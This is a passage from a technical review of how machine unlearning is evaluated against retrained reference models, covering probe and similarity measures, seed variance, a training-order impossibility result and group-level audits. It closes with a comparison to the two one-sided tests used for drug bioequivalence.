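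Compared with retraining, the methods differ more than the word "shallow" suggests. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn under-forget by about 15 points. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, over-forgets by ten points, and SVD, which removes directions associated with the forgotten class, over-forgets by more than 15. On CIFAR-100, every method in the table leaves the class harder to recover than retraining does. Oddly, the retrained model also beats the original there, but one class has only 100 test images, so the result may depend on which class was forgotten. Gao and colleagues propose a method that lowers probe accuracy further, and they count that as an improvement. Without the retrained model's score as a floor, this standard would reward over-forgetting inside the network.

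The target also depends on how the evaluator trains the probe. When Yong and colleagues removed the aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, their probe recognised 45.1% of them in a retrained model, compared with 77.4% for Gao and colleagues, so a single fixed threshold wouldn't suit both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest training a small group of retrained models from different seeds and measuring, at each layer, how far the unlearned model's probe score is from the group's average. A score well above the group's range suggests that information about the removed data remains, and a score well below it suggests over-forgetting. They report every layer because probing only some could miss information hidden in the others.

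### Ten retrained models as a reference

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Yong and colleagues measured how similar retrained models were to each other, using ten ResNet-18 networks trained without the forgotten class. They then resampled the ten models 10,000 times and counted an unlearned model as detectably different if it fell outside the resulting range at least 95% of the time. Training the ten networks took about one hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

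| Model | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, retained classes | Linear probe, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of retrained models | 0.777–0.836 | 0.914–0.936 | – |
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |

The four unlearned models in the table all had a forget accuracy of 0%. SSD is selective synaptic dampening, which also appeared in the earlier detection experiments, and POUR-P removes the forgotten class from the features by projection. Yong and colleagues tested seven methods on six measures and detected all of them every time, except that POUR-P's results for retained images were inconclusive on two measures. The extra retrained model passed five of the six and was inconclusive on the sixth.

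Shared ancestry explains little of the CKA result. On retained classes, the original model is about as close to the retrained models as they are to each other, so coming from a different training run doesn't by itself make a network less similar to them. On the forgotten class, the original model's similarity falls to 0.580, presumably because it learned that class from labelled examples. SSD and POUR-P are only slightly closer to the retrained models, and probes still detect the class easily in both, which is consistent with a remaining trace of it.

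This isn't true of SCRUB. Its CKA with the retrained models on the forgotten class is lower than the original model's, so unlearning moved it away from them, but its probe accuracy is almost the same as theirs. Amnesiac unlearning moved the model much further away. A low CKA can mean either that a model still treats the forgotten class as it did before unlearning or that unlearning scrambled its features. The phrase "erased, but not gone" describes only the first case.

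Ancestry is a greater problem for another of the six measures. Yong and colleagues take the average features of the retained images and compare the direction in which unlearning moved them with the direction in which retraining moved them. Two retrained models agree with a cosine of about 0.54, whereas SCRUB gets −0.28. But two shifts from a common starting point tend to agree anyway. If the original's average is a vector o and the two retrained models' averages are vectors a and b, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, then

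cos(a − o, b − o) = |o|² / (2|o|²) = 0.5.

An unlearned model starts at o and may move in a direction unrelated to b. Its cosine would then be near 0 even if it had forgotten perfectly, so only the part of SCRUB's result below zero needs another explanation.

### Starting from the same seed

An evaluator can separate the effects of inherited weights from those of leftover data by training the original and retrained models from the same initial weights. If nothing else in training differs, any differences between the two models come from the forget set. Yong and colleagues come close to this, since their CIFAR-10 networks began with weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, but they don't say whether all the networks used the same copy.

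Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, built the control into their design. They trained small networks with 128 features on ten tables of records, such as bank customers and heart patients. The original and retrained models shared a seed, and each training step used all the data, so the order of the examples couldn't drive them apart. With matching coordinates, they could compare a single record's features across two models by taking the cosine. Their main measure is

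M2 = average cosine over forgotten records − median cosine over retained records,

where each cosine compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Zero means that the two models agree about forgotten records as well as they do about retained ones. Cosma and Finke read a negative value as a leftover trace. They tested four methods with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. M2 was negative in all 12 cases and significantly so in ten, although on average a membership attack stayed within five points of chance. The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.005.

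Part of the gap comes from subtracting a median from an average. A minority of retained records match poorly and pull their average below their median, so even a random group of retained records would tend to get a negative M2. For finetuning with a 1% forget set, M2 is −0.0011 with the median and +0.0001 with the average. Using averages for both groups leaves three of the 12 results significant and reverses the sign of five. Cosma and Finke report this, but defend the median by showing that M2 is centred near zero for pairs of retrained models. However, those pairs have different seeds, and M2 is supposed to need a shared seed.

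Some of the gap in M2 may come from damage done by unlearning, not from leftover traces of the forgotten records. Another of the paper's measures, M3, is how much the cosine similarity between a model's features for the forgotten records and the retrained model's features changed after unlearning, on average. M3 was negative for all four methods, so the original model was closer to the retrained model than the unlearned models were. A leftover trace can't move a model away from the retrained one, so the unlearning itself must have done so.

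The shared seed also stops helping under more ordinary training. When Cosma and Finke trained in batches of 128 records, M2 changed sign for three of the four methods and was no longer significant for the fourth, because different batches had made the original and retrained models develop differently. For large networks, a better control may be the one suggested earlier for detection attacks, in which an evaluator measures how "unlearning" changes a network that never saw the forget set.

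M4 is a reference-free measure, meaning that it does not need a second model. For each forgotten record, it finds the retained record with the most similar representation in the unlearned model, then ranks that similarity against those between retained records and their own closest retained matches. A rank of 0.5 means that the forgotten record blends in with the retained ones. A higher rank is supposed to indicate memorisation, and a lower one means that unlearning pushed the record too far away. On a network trained to classify faces by gender, with a forget set of 1% of the photographs, M4 was 0.94 before unlearning, and no method brought it to 0.5.

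It isn't clear that 0.5 is the right target, because retrained models in the tables deviated from it in much the same way as unlearned ones, and the deviation depended on the dataset. The face result is also a strange sign of memorisation, because all the photographs of each chosen person were in the forget set, so the unusually close neighbours of those photographs were photographs of other people. An evaluator would need the retrained model's M4 to interpret the unlearned model's, which removes the measure's main advantage.

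### True deletions that an evaluator misses

Even a perfect deletion may be impossible to detect. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, retrained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one known example at a time. They then tried to detect each deletion using a membership attack with a limited false-alarm rate. The attack did better than chance on average but missed many deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it failed with the 36 dimensions that the head uses but succeeded with 256 dimensions of the same models' features. Other deletions went undetected in every space they tried.

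These misses are a limitation for an auditor who wants proof that a developer deleted something. They matter less when the standard is closeness to a retrained model, because a developer can sometimes meet that standard by doing nothing if the record made no measurable difference.

Luo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many dimensions an evaluator needs to tell n deletions apart. The evaluator summarises each deletion as a list of d numbers and has one linear score per example. Example j's score must be at least a when j is the deleted example, and between −b and b when another one is. Put the scores in an n × n matrix, with one row per deletion, and divide each column by its diagonal entry. The diagonal is now all ones, and every other entry is at most ρ = b/a in size. A matrix's rank is at least its squared trace divided by the sum of its squared entries, and here the rank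 can't exceed d. Therefore

d ≥ n² / (n + n(n − 1)ρ²) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

If other deletions must not affect the scores at all, ρ is 0 and the evaluator needs n dimensions. For n = 256 examples and ρ = 0.1, the minimum is 73. This bound never exceeds 1/ρ², which is 100 here, but a second bound shows that for a fixed ρ below one half, the number of dimensions d must grow at least in proportion to log n. Both bounds are necessary but not sufficient conditions for linear scores.

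A toy task shows how much the choice of measurements matters. Luo and colleagues trained models to generate 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, then retrained them with a different combination left out each time. Counting colours and shapes separately in 1,020 outputs did not reliably identify any of the deletions, but counting combinations in the same outputs identified all 256. The separate counts have only 30 independent dimensions, so the theorem puts ρ at 17.2% or more. The actual value was 77.5%, so a shortage of dimensions explains only part of the failure. The larger problem was that a missing red circle and a missing red triangle are hard to tell apart when colours and shapes are counted separately.

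When a request covers several records, a partial deletion can look complete. Suppose someone asks for records 1 and 2 to be deleted, and the measurements after deleting both are exactly halfway between the measurements after deleting records 1 and 3 and the measurements after deleting records 2 and 3. A linear score for the full deletion is then the average of the scores for the two partial deletions, so at least one partial deletion scores as high as the full one or higher.

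For each of the 120 pairs among 16 records, Luo and colleagues checked whether any score would give other deletions at most 25% of what it gave the correct one. When the comparisons involved only unrelated records, such a score existed for every pair. After they replaced 28 of the 91 comparisons with deletions that included one of the two records, no pair had one. An evaluator who checks whether a developer removed all of a person's photographs should therefore include comparisons with models from which only some of those photographs were removed.

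## Which retrained model serves as the reference, and what to do without one

A developer who retrains a model without the forget set has to choose a batch size, a number of training steps, a random seed and, if training has several stages, their order. Each choice changes the resulting model, so the same retain set can produce different retrained models. An evaluator therefore has to state which training runs count as the reference.

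### Choosing a family of retrained models

The obvious reference is a family of models trained with the original model's recipe on all its data except the forget set, with varying random seeds. The recipe matters because even a correctly retrained model can look like a failure if its recipe was different. A statistical test by Ribero and colleagues flagged models trained only on the retain set because they had used a different batch size or half as many steps. But if the family included every reasonable recipe, its range would be so wide that a poor unlearning method could easily fall within it.

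*Position* (2026), a paper on how language-model researchers use the term "machine unlearning", recommends that researchers report where the reference model came from and ideally use one whose hyperparameters match the original model's. If retraining isn't feasible, they should name the strongest reasonable substitute.

For language models, "from scratch" also needs a definition. In MUSE and TOFU, the retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights as the original and skips the forget set only during later training. This makes retraining practical, but the comparison covers only what the model learned in that later training. To judge the unlearning of an ability that comes from pretraining, the reference would have to be a model pretrained on filtered data.

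Repeated training runs differ even when the recipe is fixed. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small open language models on invented facts, some to be forgotten and some to be kept. Their reference model was trained in the same sequence, but without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt it, the loss on a fact changed by at most 0.93 nats (units of loss under the natural logarithm) in nine cases out of ten. A change of 0.93 nats multiplies or divides a probability by 2.5. In the noisiest of the five model families, the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. Yang and Yeung therefore call a single retrained model "one realization of retraining, not a unique counterfactual".

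The seed of the *original* model can matter even more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. Many papers train one original model and repeat only the unlearning. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

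(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I,

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning method's own randomness. Increasing J shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, an older method, the two variances of forget accuracy averaged 38.6 and 22.9 when the request removed a whole class. With one original model, the standard error can't fall below √38.6, or about 6.2 percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats the unlearning. Ten original models with one run each bring it down to 2.5 points.

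Selective synaptic dampening is deterministic, so repeating it on the same original model adds no information. Its forget accuracy varied so much between original models that getting a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take about 1,750 original models on average, while random labelling needed only one. The retrained baseline usually varied less than the unlearned models did, so an evaluator who can train only a limited number of models may gain more from extra original models than from extra retrained ones.

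*SUPREME* (2026) found a similar spread with ten seeds. After random labelling, the difference in accuracy from the retrained model had a standard deviation of 34 points, although this also includes the effect of drawing a new forget set each time.

### The impossibility result

Language models usually go through several stages of training after pretraining. A developer may first train a model to follow instructions, then teach it facts about some subject, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. In October 2025, Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research group at Princeton University, argued in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages prevents a large class of fast unlearning methods from achieving retrain equivalence. These *local* methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, so their running time depends on the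 size of that set rather than the whole dataset, which makes them practical for very large models.

The proof uses linear regression in two stages, A and B. Each stage fits the weights θ to its own data, with a penalty μ‖θ − θ_prev‖² for moving away from the weights θ_prev it started with. The later stage partly overwrites the earlier one, so if the data come from continuous distributions, the weights from training on A then B differ with probability one from those from training on B then A. Δ₀ denotes this difference.

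The developer now runs gradient ascent on the squared error over k forget examples, with inputs X, targets y and step size η:

θ ← θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

Apply the same step to both models and subtract. The targets cancel, and after t steps the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

M has no negative eigenvalues. Along each eigenvector in the span of the forget examples, a step multiplies the gap by 1 + λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue and is positive. Outside that span, the gap doesn't change. The initial gap almost certainly has some component in the span, so the difference between the two models' predictions on test data eventually grows exponentially.

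For example, suppose a model has one weight, its prediction for the only forgotten example equals that weight, and the correct answer is 0. One training order ends with a weight of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies both weights by 1.1, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.26 after ten steps and to 11.7 after fifty.

If two models' predictions are more than 2τ apart, the triangle inequality implies that they can't both be within τ of the same retrained model. After enough steps, gradient ascent must therefore fail for at least one of the two training orders, whatever the tolerance. The Princeton researchers call this an impossibility triangle because a method can have at most two of three properties: being local, working without knowledge of the training order, and achieving retrain equivalence.

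### Experiments on language models

The experiments used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through four stages of further training:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests.

The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three always came in the order listed. The researchers then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. This gave 20 trained models and 60 unlearned ones.

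The loss of accuracy on mathematics problems after unlearning varied by over 20% depending on the training order. In all but one case, forgetting was slowest when training on the refusals came immediately before unlearning. For two of the Llama models, versions that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged during it, so an evaluator can't predict the outcome from a model's initial behaviour alone.

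In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three responses to the same 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded agreements to help. They trained the responses in all six possible orders and then unlearned one of the agreements. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but in the two that began with it, the other agreement became unlikely as well.

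The paper calls the narrower result superficial forgetting and describes it as often undesirable. That makes sense for a developer who wants to remove the model's willingness to help. Under retrain equivalence, however, the other agreement belongs to the retain set. A retrained model would still have learned it, so losing it could be unintended damage.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers gradient ascent in a linear model, and the experiments extend the finding to two other local methods. Neither covers methods that also train on the retain set, as many of the image methods in earlier sections do. They also don't cover cases where developers prepare for deletion during training, for example by dividing the data among sub-models, or certified methods that limit the remaining difference by other means. The Princeton researchers accept that a method can avoid the problem by giving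 up locality, but they warn that the amount of retain data needed typically grows with the data's complexity.

The theorem, as proved, does not cover early stopping. Its exponential bound holds only after a number of steps that depends on the data, and until then the gap may be smaller than the tolerance. In the one-weight example, suppose a retrained model would predict 1. The model that starts at 0.1 reaches that prediction after about 24 steps, and the one that starts at 0.2 after about 17. No single number of steps suits both, but a developer who knew the target could stop each at the right time. Georgiev and colleagues found the same missing-target problem in image classifiers. With many weights, the gap grows at different rates in different directions, so there may be no right time to stop.

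Early stopping looks less promising in the experiments than in the theorem. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps, and the divergence persisted across learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. But the researchers set no tolerance, so it isn't clear when the differences became too large to accept.

The corollary also depends on using one retrained model for both orders. If the forget set is a few records from stage A, retraining without them in each order gives two different references, so the two unlearned models should differ. If the references in the one-weight example predicted 1 and 2, the same 24 steps would bring each model within about 0.03 of its own reference. Running gradient ascent for much longer would still ruin both models, but that also happens with a single training order. With a separate reference for each order, the proof no longer shows that a well-timed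 local method must fail.

The objection doesn't apply when the forget set is an entire stage. Leaving out stage A gives the same training run, on B alone, whichever stage came first. In the main experiments, the forget set is the whole refusal stage. Without it, all four orders reduce to instructions, invented authors and mathematics, in that sequence, so they share one family of retrained models. Unlearned models that differ by more than twice the tolerance can't all be within the tolerance of that family. These experiments are better evidence than the theorem for the claim that training order matters in practice, but comparing the orders with each other doesn't measure how close any of them came to retraining.

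An evaluator should therefore retrain with the training stages in their original order, and test an unlearning method on original models trained in several orders. An auditor who has only a model's published weights may not know the order, and without it can't specify the reference family.

### Checking the reference before using it

In their study of models that answer questions about pictures, Khan and colleagues write that their retrained model "is not a gold-standard oracle". The retain set may contain information related to the forget set, the reference depends on one training recipe, and other models trained on the retain set could be equally valid. They also trained it by adjusting a small set of weights added to a pretrained model, rather than retraining from random weights.

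They still use it, but only when the original model has memorised the forget set, the scoring distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the training code does what the researchers intended.

For memorisation, Khan and colleagues require the original model's forget accuracy to be at least 15 points above the retrained model's, which is roughly three standard errors with 100 forget questions. Retain accuracy may differ by at most three points, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set. One benchmark of invented personal profiles failed because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained one 6.2%. This 12.7-point gap leaves little room to rank unlearning methods. Khan and colleagues concede that the benchmark would have passed with a threshold of 12 points.

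MMBench, a widely used set of picture questions, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, repeated with the answer options in a different order. A random split of 1,000 rows puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. A reference model retrained on that set therefore learns many of the questions it is supposed never to have seen.

Lenient scoring can hide memorisation completely. One common rule marks an answer correct if the correct option's letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87% with the correct letter as the answer key and 84% with a deliberately wrong one. On properly trained models, this rule reduced the gap between the original and retrained models from 18 points to 4 on MMBench, and to −1 on a second benchmark.

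To test the third condition, Khan and colleagues put known bugs back into their code. With the correct code, forget accuracy rose 31 points more than test accuracy. This gap fell to 2 points when they trained for one pass instead of several, and to −4 when they included the prompt and image in the loss. Both runs finished without an error message, but the memorisation check detected both bugs.

One retrained model can still be too few. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues showed the models every question with its options in several orders. Of the forget questions that unlearned models got wrong in the usual order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The gap may reflect hidden knowledge, but the retrained model got only 18 of the 100 forget questions wrong, so its 6% is a single question. A model retrained with another seed could easily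 have two or three such questions.

Even with a good reference model, an evaluator needs test questions that the unlearning method didn't train on. Yang and Yeung selected unlearned models that were close to the retrained one on the phrasings used during training and unlearning. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, the models' loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which means they gave the forgotten answers about 17 times the probability expected if no knowledge remained.

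### Auditing without retraining

Training hundreds of reference models, as the competition organisers did, is infeasible for a large language model. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) also object in principle to making routine audits depend on retraining, since approximate unlearning exists to avoid it. A provider who already had the retrained model could deploy that instead.

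The argument is convincing for audits of individual requests but weaker for research on methods, because the results of that research may carry over to later requests. Wang and colleagues themselves used retrained models on five datasets to validate their alternative.

Their score compares an example's confidence in the original and unlearned models with that of examples neither model trained on. For each model, the auditor fits a bell curve to the confidence on unseen examples and calculates h, the share of the curve that lies above the example's own confidence. One half of the final score is

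(1 + h_unlearned − h_original) / 2.

Suppose unseen examples have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both models, and a training example starts at 5, so h_original is about 0.001. If unlearning lowers the example to 2, it looks like a typical unseen one and scores 0.75. If unlearning lowers it to −3, far below almost every unseen example, it scores nearly 1.

The other half of the score also rises as confidence falls, so the measure rewards over-forgetting, as a removal score does. Wang and colleagues propose warnings about "over-unlearning", but they use the term for collateral damage, meaning unwanted changes to retained examples. The single bell curve also ignores differences between easy and hard examples, which is the weakness that per-example attacks exploit.

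### Unseen examples as stand-ins

Other researchers use unseen examples to estimate what a retrained model would do. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) collects the original model's predictions on held-out examples and trains the model to make similar predictions on the forget set. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses unseen validation data to correct the original model's scores on the forget set, then tests whether the unlearned model's scores have the same distribution. With 400 forgotten and 400 validation examples, its results largely agreed with those from a real retrained model.

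This stand-in works best when the forget set is a random sample, because unseen examples from the same source are then equally difficult on average. It can't provide a target for each example. It also fails when the deletion changes what the model can do with new examples. If a developer removes all the aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, the original model still recognises most aeroplanes it hasn't seen, so the stand-in would set a target near the original model's accuracy, although the right target is zero. For a single novel or one person's medical history, there may be no comparable unseen data.

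### A test on groups of examples

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for signs of training in a group of examples instead of in each one. They split the group into random halves of n examples and record the network's activations. They then compute the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence:

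HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K holds the similarities between every pair of examples in one half, L holds those for the other half, and H subtracts averages. The method shuffles the second half 200 times to get a distribution of values, then does the same for a group from the retain set and a group of test examples. Unlearning passes if the forget group's distribution is closer to the test group's than to the retain group's.

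The idea is that training makes the activations of different training examples depend on each other. But the two random halves have no natural pairing, and averaging over all possible shuffles gives

n²(1 − k̄)(1 − l̄) / (n − 1)³,

where k̄ and l̄ are the average similarities within the two halves. The average HSIC therefore depends only on how spread out the activations are in each half. Training may well change that spread, which would explain why the test works, but unlearning can also change it without removing the data's influence.

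On retrained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data removed, the test distinguished groups of 1,000 training examples from untrained ones with an F1 score of 0.95. On a simpler network it reached only 0.66. Zhang and colleagues then applied the test to unlearned ResNet-18 networks:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Membership attack success | Forget groups judged untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
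| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

The membership attack doesn't distinguish four of the five models from each other, but the group test clearly separates Unroll from the retrained model. Unroll's forget accuracy, which is six points too high, was already some evidence of this difference. For the Sparsity method, the group test's F1 score fell to 0.62 on groups whose status was known, so the 51% means little.

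Zhang and colleagues rate a method as better when a higher share of its forget groups are judged untrained. Retraining reaches only 87%, so a method that reached 100% would appear to beat it. They also acknowledge that the test may react to general damage to the network. The test gives no result for an individual record, and its forget groups were random samples of hundreds of examples, quite unlike one person's photographs. The auditor doesn't need a retrained model, but needs a stored sample of the training data and a matching sample of unseen data.

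### Tasks with a known answer

A researcher can also design a task so simple that the correct result of a deletion is known in advance. Luo and colleagues do this with their coloured shapes. Each of the 256 combinations appears once in the training data, so a model that has unlearned the red circle should never produce it and should produce each of the other 255 combinations with probability 1/255. They tested 20 baselines, and only retraining from scratch handled every possible deletion.

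However, these probabilities describe the remaining data, and a retrained model may not match them. A model that has learned about red things and about circles might produce a red circle without ever having seen one. In that case, matching the known answer would require more forgetting than retraining achieves. A method's success or failure on coloured shapes also may not predict how well it does on a large network.

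Invented facts are closer to ordinary language-model training. Yang and Yeung test for leftover knowledge by comparing forgotten facts with similar facts the model never learned. For each fact, they take the unlearned model's loss and subtract the loss of the base model, which had seen neither group. They reject the unlearned model if the forgotten facts have significantly lower values. In a separate check, this test rejected the original model in all 45 combinations of model and seed, and accepted the retrained one in 44.

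The test can reject a model only if there are enough never-learned facts. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at once, and after they corrected for multiple tests, the p-value had to be at most 1/400 to reject a model, so no model could fail, however much it retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value dropped to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 unlearned models.

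Passing is weak evidence of closeness, because the test detects only under-forgetting. Among the 322 models that passed, the median gap between forgotten and never-learned facts was 1.93 nats, about twice the 0.93 nats by which rebuilding the reference could shift a result. A developer can also cheat. When Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from a model's internal scores for the forgotten answers, the model passed every query-based test in 12 of the 45 combinations.

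They also tried a stricter standard that added two requirements. Damage to retained facts had to stay below 0.5 nats, and a model that relearned the forgotten facts had to return to within 0.5 nats of the original. The retrained model met the full standard in only one of the 45 combinations. Even the original model, which had lost nothing, failed the limit on retained facts in 41 of them. Yang and Yeung found the error only because they ran retrained models through the tests.

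## How drug regulators test for equivalence

Drug regulators have decades of practice in deciding when a copy is close enough to an original. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as an established medicine, but its fillers, coatings or production methods may differ, which can change how quickly and how completely the ingredient reaches the blood. The maker of the original had to show in large trials that it helps patients. Repeating those trials for every copy would be expensive and would put more patients through experiments to answer a settled question. Instead, the manufacturer of a generic has to show *bioequivalence*, which means that the body absorbs the ingredient from the copy at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent as from the original. If the two drugs produce similar levels of the ingredient in the blood, they should have similar effects.

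In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on applications to sell generics, known as ANDAs. For most products, FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends a *crossover trial*, usually in healthy volunteers. Each volunteer takes both products in random order, with a long enough gap for the first dose to leave the body. Staff take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose and use them to calculate *Cmax*, the highest concentration reached, and *AUC*, the area under the curve of concentration against time, which measures total exposure. Because everyone takes both products, lasting differences between people cancel out, leaving mostly *within-person variation*, which is how much one person's results change from dose to dose even with the same product.

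### Why finding no difference proves nothing

An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two products are the same and rejects it if the data would be surprising if it were true. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that the products are the same. As Hemerik (2026) writes in *Multiple Testing*, a statistics text, when a test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, "we simply do not make a claim at all".

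Suppose a manufacturer tests a copy of a drug on 12 volunteers, within-person variation is 40%, and average exposure from the copy is 0.75 times that from the original. The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. A regulator who took that as proof of equivalence would approve a copy that seems to deliver a quarter less of the drug. Now suppose another manufacturer tests a much better copy on 400 volunteers, with 20% variation and an observed ratio of 0.97. The p-value is about 0.03, so the same regulator would reject this copy because its larger, more precise trial detected a 3% difference, which would rarely matter to a patient.

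US law defines bioequivalence to mean that a drug's rate and extent of absorption do "not show a significant difference" from those of the original. This wording resembles the ordinary test, but the FDA's statistical method requires much more.

### Two one-sided tests

Regulators solve this problem by reversing the null hypothesis. They presume that the products differ by at least a stated margin, and the applicant has to produce data that would be unlikely if they did. The margin normally allows a ratio of copy to original between 80% and 125%, so the applicant has to reject two hypotheses, that the true ratio is 80% or less and that it is 125% or more. This procedure is called *TOST*, short for two one-sided tests. Donald Schuirmann described it in a 1987 paper that the FDA still cites.

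The calculation uses logarithms. Let D be the average difference between the logarithms of the two products' results, so that D = 0 means a ratio of 1. The natural logarithms of 0.80 and 1.25 are −0.223 and +0.223. If SE is the standard error of D, the two tests require

(D + 0.223) / SE > t

(0.223 − D) / SE > t,

where t is the value that a t-statistic exceeds by chance 5% of the time, about 1.72 for a trial with 24 people. Rearranging gives

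D − t · SE > −0.223

D + t · SE < 0.223.

The left sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval for D. TOST is therefore equivalent to checking that the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%, which is how regulators usually state the rule. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) adds that this shortcut is valid only if the two tails are equal.

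Using two tests doesn't double the risk of approving a bad copy, because a copy must pass both. If the true ratio is exactly 80%, the copy has a 5% chance of passing the first test, and requiring the second can only reduce its chance of approval.

Schuirmann compared TOST with an older method, the power approach, in which a manufacturer claimed equivalence if a trial found no significant difference and had a good chance of detecting a 20% difference if there was one. The second condition rules out very small trials, but the method still tests the wrong null hypothesis. Once a trial is large enough to meet that condition, the copy passes if |D| is less than a multiple of SE. Greater precision therefore makes passing harder, whereas it makes passing easier under TOST, which requires |D| to be less than 0.223 − t · SE.

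### Where 80% and 125% come from

The limits of 80% and 125% are reciprocals, so a 20% shortfall falls exactly on a limit whichever product has it. If the original delivers 80% as much as the copy, the copy delivers 1/0.80 = 125% as much as the original. On a log scale, the two limits are equally far from zero. Before regulators adopted logarithms, they used limits of 80% to 120%, under which the result could depend on which product was divided by which. A ratio of 0.82 would pass, but swapping the products would give a ratio of 1.22, which would fail.

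The choice of 20% is a convention. According to a footnote in the FDA draft, the limits generally rest on "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should be kept off the market. The draft doesn't derive them from data on how patients respond to particular drugs. The agency's 1992 guidance already combined logarithms, TOST and the 80% to 125% range. The final version of the draft, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026. Its announcement lists clarifications on topics such as sample size and outlying results, and additions on special cases.

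Most major regulators now share the basic rule. It appears in M13A, a guideline on ordinary tablets and capsules from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The FDA adopted the guideline in October 2024, and in January 2025 M13A replaced the corresponding parts of the European Medicines Agency's guideline, EMA (2010). Regulators apply the limits to two decimal places, so an interval that starts at 79.99% fails.

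### The same ratio in two trials

In an example crossover trial with 24 people, the observed ratio is 0.95. If the drug's within-person variation is 20%, the standard deviation on the log scale is √ln(1 + 0.20²) ≈ 0.198, and the standard error of D is 0.198 × √(2/24) ≈ 0.057. The table compares this drug with one whose within-person variation is 40%.

| | 20% variation | 40% variation |
|---|---|---|
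| Standard error of D | 0.057 | 0.111 |
| Test against the 80% limit (must exceed 1.72) | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Test against the 125% limit (must exceed 1.72) | 4.80 | 2.47 |
| 90% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.86 to 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.15 |
| Result | passes | fails |
| Observed ratios that would pass | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The second copy may be just as good as the first, but its trial does not rule out that it delivers less than 80% as much as the original. Under the reversed null hypothesis, that uncertainty counts against the applicant, who can run a larger trial. With the same ratio and the same 40% variation, 30 people would have been just enough.

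The limits of 20% below and 25% above the original apply to the whole interval, so the observed ratio has to be much closer to 1. The last row illustrates this, contrary to the common belief that a generic may deliver any amount within those limits. The 400-person trial with a ratio of 0.97 has an interval of about 0.95 to 0.99. That copy is bioequivalent to the original even though the difference between them is statistically significant.

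M13A requires applicants to fix their statistical model in advance and forbids adjustments prompted by the results. They must keep extreme values in the analysis unless a protocol violation, such as a volunteer not swallowing the tablet, was documented at the time. In rare cases, they may also exclude data from a volunteer with almost no drug in the blood.

### Why every endpoint has to pass

A generic drug normally has to match the original on both peak concentration (Cmax) and total exposure (AUC). A tablet that released its ingredient too fast might match the original's total exposure but cause a higher peak and more side effects. For a pill that combines several drugs, the FDA guideline requires equivalence for every one of them.

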